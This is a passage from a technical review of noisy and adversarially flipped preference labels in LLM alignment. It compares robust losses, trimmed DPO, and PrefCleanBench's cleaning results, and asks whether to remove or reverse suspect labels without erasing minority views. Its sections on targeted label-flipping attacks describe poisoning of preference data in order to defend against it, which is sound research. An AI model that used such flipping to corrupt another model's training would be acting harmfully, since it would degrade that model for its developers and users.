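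$$(1-\varepsilon)\,S(z)+\varepsilon\,S(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,S(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

With a symmetric loss, the expected loss on noisy labels is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the loss on correct labels, plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so the same model minimizes both losses and training doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$. On a slice where 80% of labels are wrong, the multiplier is −0.6, so minimizing the noisy loss maximizes the loss on correct labels. A model trained with a symmetric loss therefore learns the wrong preference on an inverted slice, as confidently as training allows.

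The sigmoid loss resists isolated labeling mistakes by giving them less weight. When the model favors the better answer by 3 points, an inverted label has a gradient weight of 0.95 in DPO but only 0.05 with the sigmoid loss. A correct label has a weight of about 0.05 in both. But a correct label also gets very little weight under the sigmoid loss when the model strongly favors the worse answer, so the model is slow to unlearn its own mistakes.

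With unlimited data, the loss is guaranteed to rank answers correctly, but not to recover the size of the gaps between them. A correct ranking is enough to make the trained model better on average than its starting point. The error rate can differ depending on whether the first or the second answer is better, but both rates have to be below one half. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers over an older model's. That annotator is wrong on every pair where the older model did better, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

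The experiments tested the method only with random label flips. In one, a network learned to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of labels reversed, its accuracy was 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the logistic loss.

The gains for language models were smaller. With 40% of labels reversed, the sigmoid loss raised the win rate from 79.6% to 82.1% on HH-RLHF and from 55.5% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. More than half of each gain was already present with no labels reversed. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on the pair, which they consider common in real data.

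### Trimming pairs that could do the most damage

Some other methods use the model's own predictions to weight each label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) mentions ROPO, which gives uncertain pairs less influence, and Dr.DPO, which allows for differences between the training data and the true distribution. In the version of Dr.DPO that Yang and colleagues tested, a label that the model gives a 90% chance of being right counts nine times as much as one it gives a 10% chance. Once a model has learned an inverted slice, this weighting favors the wrong labels.

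Yang and colleagues' trimmed DPO doesn't try to identify wrong labels. It calculates how much reversing each label would change the gradient:

$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\rVert,$$

where $\psi$ is a list of numbers describing an answer. The score is the same whichever answer someone recorded as the winner, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the label. The method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

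The guarantee holds for any attack that reverses at most $K$ of the $N$ labels. If $\delta$ is the highest score among the remaining pairs, the reversed labels that survive can shift the average gradient by no more than

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Removing pairs also changes the gradient, even if their labels were correct, and the theorem adds a term for this. The resulting bound is never smaller than the simplest bound for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. So the theorem bounds the damage but doesn't prove that trimming reduces it. It also applies only to models whose scores are linear in $\psi$, and only if $K$ is at least the true number of reversed labels.

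The table compares the defenses on SHP with 30% of the labels reversed. The drift penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point.

| Method | Random | Greatest potential effect | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with drift penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Dr.DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimmed DPO | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimmed DPO with drift penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

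Trimmed DPO did very well in the middle column because the attacker had reversed exactly the labels it removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data. In the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the reversed labels, and on its own it did worse than no defense. Most of the improvement in that attack came from the drift penalty, but when the flips were random, the penalty left the model further from clean training.

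These defenses can do more harm than good when few labels are wrong. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF, Yang and colleagues used a targeted attack to reverse 5% of the labels, about the share that appear to be clear errors in that dataset. Ordinary DPO ended up 0.015 from clean training, compared with 0.039 for trimmed DPO with the drift penalty. With 20% of labels reversed, the penalized version was closer to clean training, at 0.066 compared with 0.083 for ordinary DPO.

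## Does cleaning beat robust training, and should a suspect label be reversed or removed?

Cleaning beat robust DPO in the main benchmark that has tested both, and removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Reversal does better when there is strong evidence that a label is wrong, such as a careful human check of the pair or answers to gold questions showing that the annotator inverts labels. Removing or reversing a label is risky when the annotator honestly holds a minority view.

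### How PrefCleanBench tested cleaning

*Clean First, Align Later* (Samuel Yeh and Sharon Li, September 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data. Ten of the methods come from five tests for suspect labels, each with one version that removes the suspect pairs and one that reverses their labels. One test uses GPT-4o's scores, another uses models trained on the dataset, and two use votes by six public reward models. The fifth compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each answer.

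Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B on each version, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored each trained model's answers. Higher scores are better, but the scale is arbitrary. The table shows results for the best test, a majority vote of the six reward models.

| Dataset | Uncleaned | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
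|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Across five tests and four datasets, removal scored higher than reversal in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, and reversal did so in only 3. The clearest exception was in HH-RLHF, among labels that all six reward models rejected. Reversing those labels gave a score of 6.84, and removing the pairs gave 6.28.

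### Cleaning compared with robust DPO

Yeh and Li also trained models with robust DPO, both on the original data and on the data without the pairs that most of the six reward models rejected.

| Dataset | DPO, uncleaned | Robust DPO, uncleaned | DPO, cleaned | Robust DPO, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 4.24 | 7.29 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.66 | 4.25 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 4.90 | 8.48 | 6.04 |
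| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.83 | 6.16 |

Cleaning raised the score with both ordinary and robust DPO, but switching from ordinary to robust DPO lowered it on every dataset. Even on cleaned data, robust DPO scored below ordinary DPO on the original data. Across eight losses, this kind of cleaning raised the score in 30 of 32 cases. It was less reliable across five starting models, helping all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but only half the time on the other two datasets.

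The comparison may be unfair to robust DPO, whose results depend on the flip rate it assumes. The published list of training settings omits this rate and gives a single learning rate for all the losses, although robust DPO produces a larger gradient on every pair. The benchmark also omits FA-DPO, which estimates a flip rate for each pair. The results are good evidence against using robust DPO as a substitute for cleaning, but we can't infer much from them about how well a carefully tuned robust loss could do.

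### How far to trust the scores

All the scores above come from one reward model. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models for ordinary DPO, but not for robust DPO. With both, removal by majority vote scored better than reversal on all four datasets, and better than no cleaning in seven of eight comparisons.

GPT-4o also compared the cleaned and uncleaned models' answers to 200 prompts per dataset. After removal by majority vote, the cleaned model won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. These figures count ties in the cleaned model's favor, so a model no better than the original would also score above 50%.

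None of the datasets has verified labels, so nobody can tell how many inverted labels each method found or how many correct ones it threw away. Reward models also tend to score responses similarly. If six of them choose which pairs to remove and a seventh scores the result, part of the gain may just be closer agreement with the scores reward models tend to give.

Some of the gain from cleaning probably has nothing to do with wrong labels. One method keeps only the roughly 6,000 most complex prompts, regardless of which answer won. It raised the HH-RLHF score to 6.72, achieving more than half of the best method's improvement. The benchmark doesn't include a baseline that removes pairs at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from training on less data.

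The PKU-SafeRLHF results are also erratic. Removing the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing a larger set that includes those same pairs raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone doesn't easily explain this, so the large gap between removal and reversal on this dataset may be partly due to luck in training.

### Why reversal has worked in other studies

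Reversal helped when Wang and colleagues applied it to the most suspect tenth of HH-RLHF. In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li ran nearly the same test with eight models instead of ten, and reversal lowered the score from 6.00 to 5.25 while removal raised it to 6.33. Wang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 judge the results, whereas Yeh and Li trained with DPO and scored the results with a reward model. Either difference could matter, and no study has tested them separately.

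Yeh and Li's explanation is that many suspect pairs aren't mislabeled. Plain mislabeling is only one of six sources of unreliability that Yeh and colleagues had found earlier. When Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The answers to these prompts tended to be generic or made up. Reversing the label on such a pair trains the model to imitate the other poor answer, while removing the pair keeps both answers out of training. Some suspect labels were also correct.

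They are less convincing on why six reward models did better than GPT-4o alone. They suggest that when both answers are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee gives mixed votes and is more likely to remove it. But removal takes four votes out of six, so reward models voting at random on such a pair would remove it only 34% of the time, less often than the single judge would.

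The strongest evidence for reversal comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project with much better checks. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million to train reward models. As an experiment, they added pairs from the discarded 14 million with the labels reversed, and the average score on seven reward-model benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In an earlier version of the dataset, reversing the labels of pairs where human annotators or AI judges preferred the rejected answer also helped at every stage.

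In a smaller test, human filtering improved a reward model by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by AI judges alone. Annotators' work added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidance for each pair. Reversal gave the Skywork model more training data than filtering did, so the 2.8-point gain isn't due only to correcting labels. The experiment measured reward models rather than chatbots trained with them.

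Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, found that reversal can help without human checks if the training method can change its mind. Their loss gives each pair three weights that add up to one, for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie:

$$q_{\text{correct}}\,L(w,l)+q_{\text{reversed}}\,L(l,w)+q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\big(1+e^{|z|}\big).$$

Here $z$ is the implied score gap between the recorded winner and loser, and $L$ is the DPO loss. The last term is smallest when the gap is zero, so it discourages a preference either way. A gap well below the recent average shifts weight towards reversal. The method recalculates the weights each time it uses a pair, so a mistaken reversal need not be permanent. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and later corrections count for more when one of the weights is clearly the largest.

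The table shows how a small model trained on UltraFeedback performed when parts of the method were removed. A win rate of 50% would match ordinary DPO.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tie option | 57.6% |
| Lower weights only, with no reversal or tie option | 53.4% |
| No reversal option | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence check | 48.9% |

These averages cover the four of seven test sets that Cho and colleagues chose because they showed the clearest trend. Over all seven, the full method averaged 54.2%, and it did worse than DPO on two. The method also reverses labels too readily to serve as an audit. When the researchers deliberately reversed 5% of the labels, it put 27% of its weight on reversal. With 20% reversed, it ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an unreversed one 73% of the time. Cho and colleagues warn against using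 the weights to judge the data.

### What to do with 100 suspect pairs

The best treatment depends on what the suspect pairs contain. Suppose that in a batch of 100 suspect pairs, each correct label does one unit of good and each wrong label does one unit of harm. A pair with no good answer does half a unit of harm whichever answer is labeled as preferred, because the model still learns to favor a poor answer. Removing the whole batch gives a total of zero.

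| Wrong labels | Correct labels | No good answer | Keep all | Reverse all | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 10 | −75 | +65 | Reverse |
| 40 | 36 | 24 | −16 | −8 | Remove |
| 35 | 55 | 10 | +15 | −25 | Keep with less weight |

Reversal fixes the 40 wrong labels, makes the 36 correct ones wrong and leaves 24 poor pairs in training. The half unit of harm assigned to each poor pair is a guess. If those pairs were harmless, reversal would beat removal, but only by 4 units.

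Among pairs where one answer is better, 55 correct labels and 35 wrong ones still favor the better answer overall, but they are right only 61% of the time. The log-odds rule gives them about a third of the weight of labels that are right 80% of the time. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes a method that learns each pair's weight, guided by a second training objective, so developers don't have to set the weights by hand. Wang and colleagues used label smoothing to reduce the influence of ambiguous pairs and reversed only the labels they considered wrong.

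A real batch of suspect labels can be close to the point where removal makes sense. Reversing the 100 labels that Min and colleagues' method ranked most suspicious (47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties) would score only 1.5. Without the ties, 55% of the reversed labels would be right, and the 85 together would carry about as much information as two or three labels from an annotator who is right 80% of the time. Removing them instead would lose almost no information.

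### Why reversal is safer for a proven inverted annotator

Suppose an annotator gets 12 of 60 gold questions right. Their true accuracy is probably between 12% and 32%, so after reversal, their labels on similar pairs should be right 68% to 88% of the time. If the gold answers are independently verified, a reward model's errors don't affect which labels are reversed. The annotator's pairs also contain no more ties or poor answers than anyone else's, while pairs that a reward model flags one at a time contain many more.

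The gold questions prove inversion only for the kind of work they test. A red-teamer who forgot to choose the more harmful reply might still label helpfulness pairs correctly, and reversing all their labels would make the correct ones wrong. If someone corrected the misunderstanding halfway through, only the labels made before then need reversing.

### When an honest minority looks inverted

The answers to the gold questions also can't depend on the annotator's values. Suppose everyone reports their own preference correctly 90% of the time, but one group prefers the opposite answer on value-laden pairs. Members of that group will match the majority's preferred answer on only 10% of those pairs, as an inverted annotator would, so the labels on those pairs alone can't distinguish the two.

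In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. As the share of disputed items grew, Dawid and Skene's annotator model and four other methods kept recovering the majority's answers but got more of the minority's wrong.

The NUTMEG model estimates a separate true answer for each group and assumes that annotators either give their group's answer or answer without considering the item. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model with one answer per item. However, it needs many labels from small groups. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy in estimating the minority's answers. When it made up 10%, accuracy was lower even with 15 labels per item.

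NUTMEG assumes that annotators either give their group's answer or label without regard to it, so it can't represent someone who systematically reverses that answer. If a whole team misread the same instructions and the researcher entered the team as a group, the model would treat its reversed labels as a sincere minority view. Distinguishing a shared mistake from a sincere view requires information about why people chose as they did.

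| Test | Inverted annotator | Person with minority values | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Some people invert only one task |
| Repeated pairs | Gives the same answer | Gives the same answer | Exposes only people who guess |
| Written reasons | May praise the answer they rejected | Support the answer they chose | A saboteur can invent reasons |
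| Comparison across topics | Reversed on every topic | Reversed only on value-laden topics | Shared blind spots are also limited to certain topics |

Checkable questions are the best place to start, because a person's politics or religion shouldn't affect their answer to an arithmetic problem. They also let us compare an annotator's labels across topics. In the example above, the minority annotator matches the majority's preferred answer on 90% of the factual pairs and 10% of the value-laden ones, while an inverted annotator with $p=0.1$ matches it on 10% of both. The overall average is less useful, because if a fifth of the pairs are value-laden, the minority annotator matches the majority 74% of the time and looks mediocre.

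Repeated pairs don't help here because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" has a stable preference, even if the researchers meant something else.

Written reasons can settle individual cases. If someone explains that answer B is more accurate and then votes for A, they probably clicked the wrong button or misread the scale. *VariErr NLI* (2024) develops a formal test of this kind for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations support them. A label counts as an error only if the people who gave it reject all of their own explanations, so an unpopular label is kept if any of them still accepts a reason they gave for it. *EVADE* (2025) explores having language models generate and check the explanations, which would save labor, but a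 model biased toward the majority's views might reject a minority's reasons.

### Should developers filter out unusual annotators?

The case for filtering is that some ratings don't express any view. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where someone had rated the same reply more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of the 44 large inconsistencies they found, they attributed 57% to people having no real preference, and removing ratings of that kind doesn't discard anyone's opinion. Demographic traits barely predicted inconsistency in their other dataset, so a filter based on inconsistency shouldn't remove mainly one group's ratings. They acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such a filter would improve a reward model.

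Ivey and colleagues' results on real data also give some support to filtering. They trained classifiers on people's ratings of politeness and tested how well the classifiers predicted the spread of opinion in each demographic group. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's cleaned labels did better than those trained on all the raw labels. On ratings of offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference.

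The argument against filtering is that most filters measure agreement, so they remove dissenting labels along with careless ones. *Clean First, Align Later* warns that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several ways of ranking annotators by reliability and removing the lowest-ranked, and found, in the words of its subtitle, that such filtering "distorts data label distributions." *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used ratings from 1,095 people and found that preserving disagreement in training reduced toxicity by 53% more than training on majority votes.

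Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted. This doesn't show that opinion divided along cultural lines. Participants accepted 65% of answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two with majority support.

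Their written justifications are better evidence, because they show coherent local or practical views behind some of the discarded answers. In one of the paper's examples, the date of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A label for either date isn't inverted, so reversing it wouldn't correct an error.

Downweighting, removing and reversing labels all exaggerate consensus when the labels reflect honest disagreement. Suppose 80 people prefer one answer to a value-laden question and 20 prefer the other. A reward model trained on all 100 labels learns a reward gap of 1.39 between the two answers. Giving the 20 labels half weight raises the gap to 2.08. Removing them makes the majority look unanimous, so the gap can grow without limit. Reversing them has the same effect and also counts 20 people as supporting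 an answer they rejected.

A developer may still have good reason to overrule the 20, for example because their preferred answer breaks a safety rule. That is a choice of which standard to apply, and it doesn't require treating their labels as mistakes. The developer can keep the original labels, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator, and apply the rule separately. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for dataset creators to publish individual annotators' preferences, which would let other researchers test a different standard.
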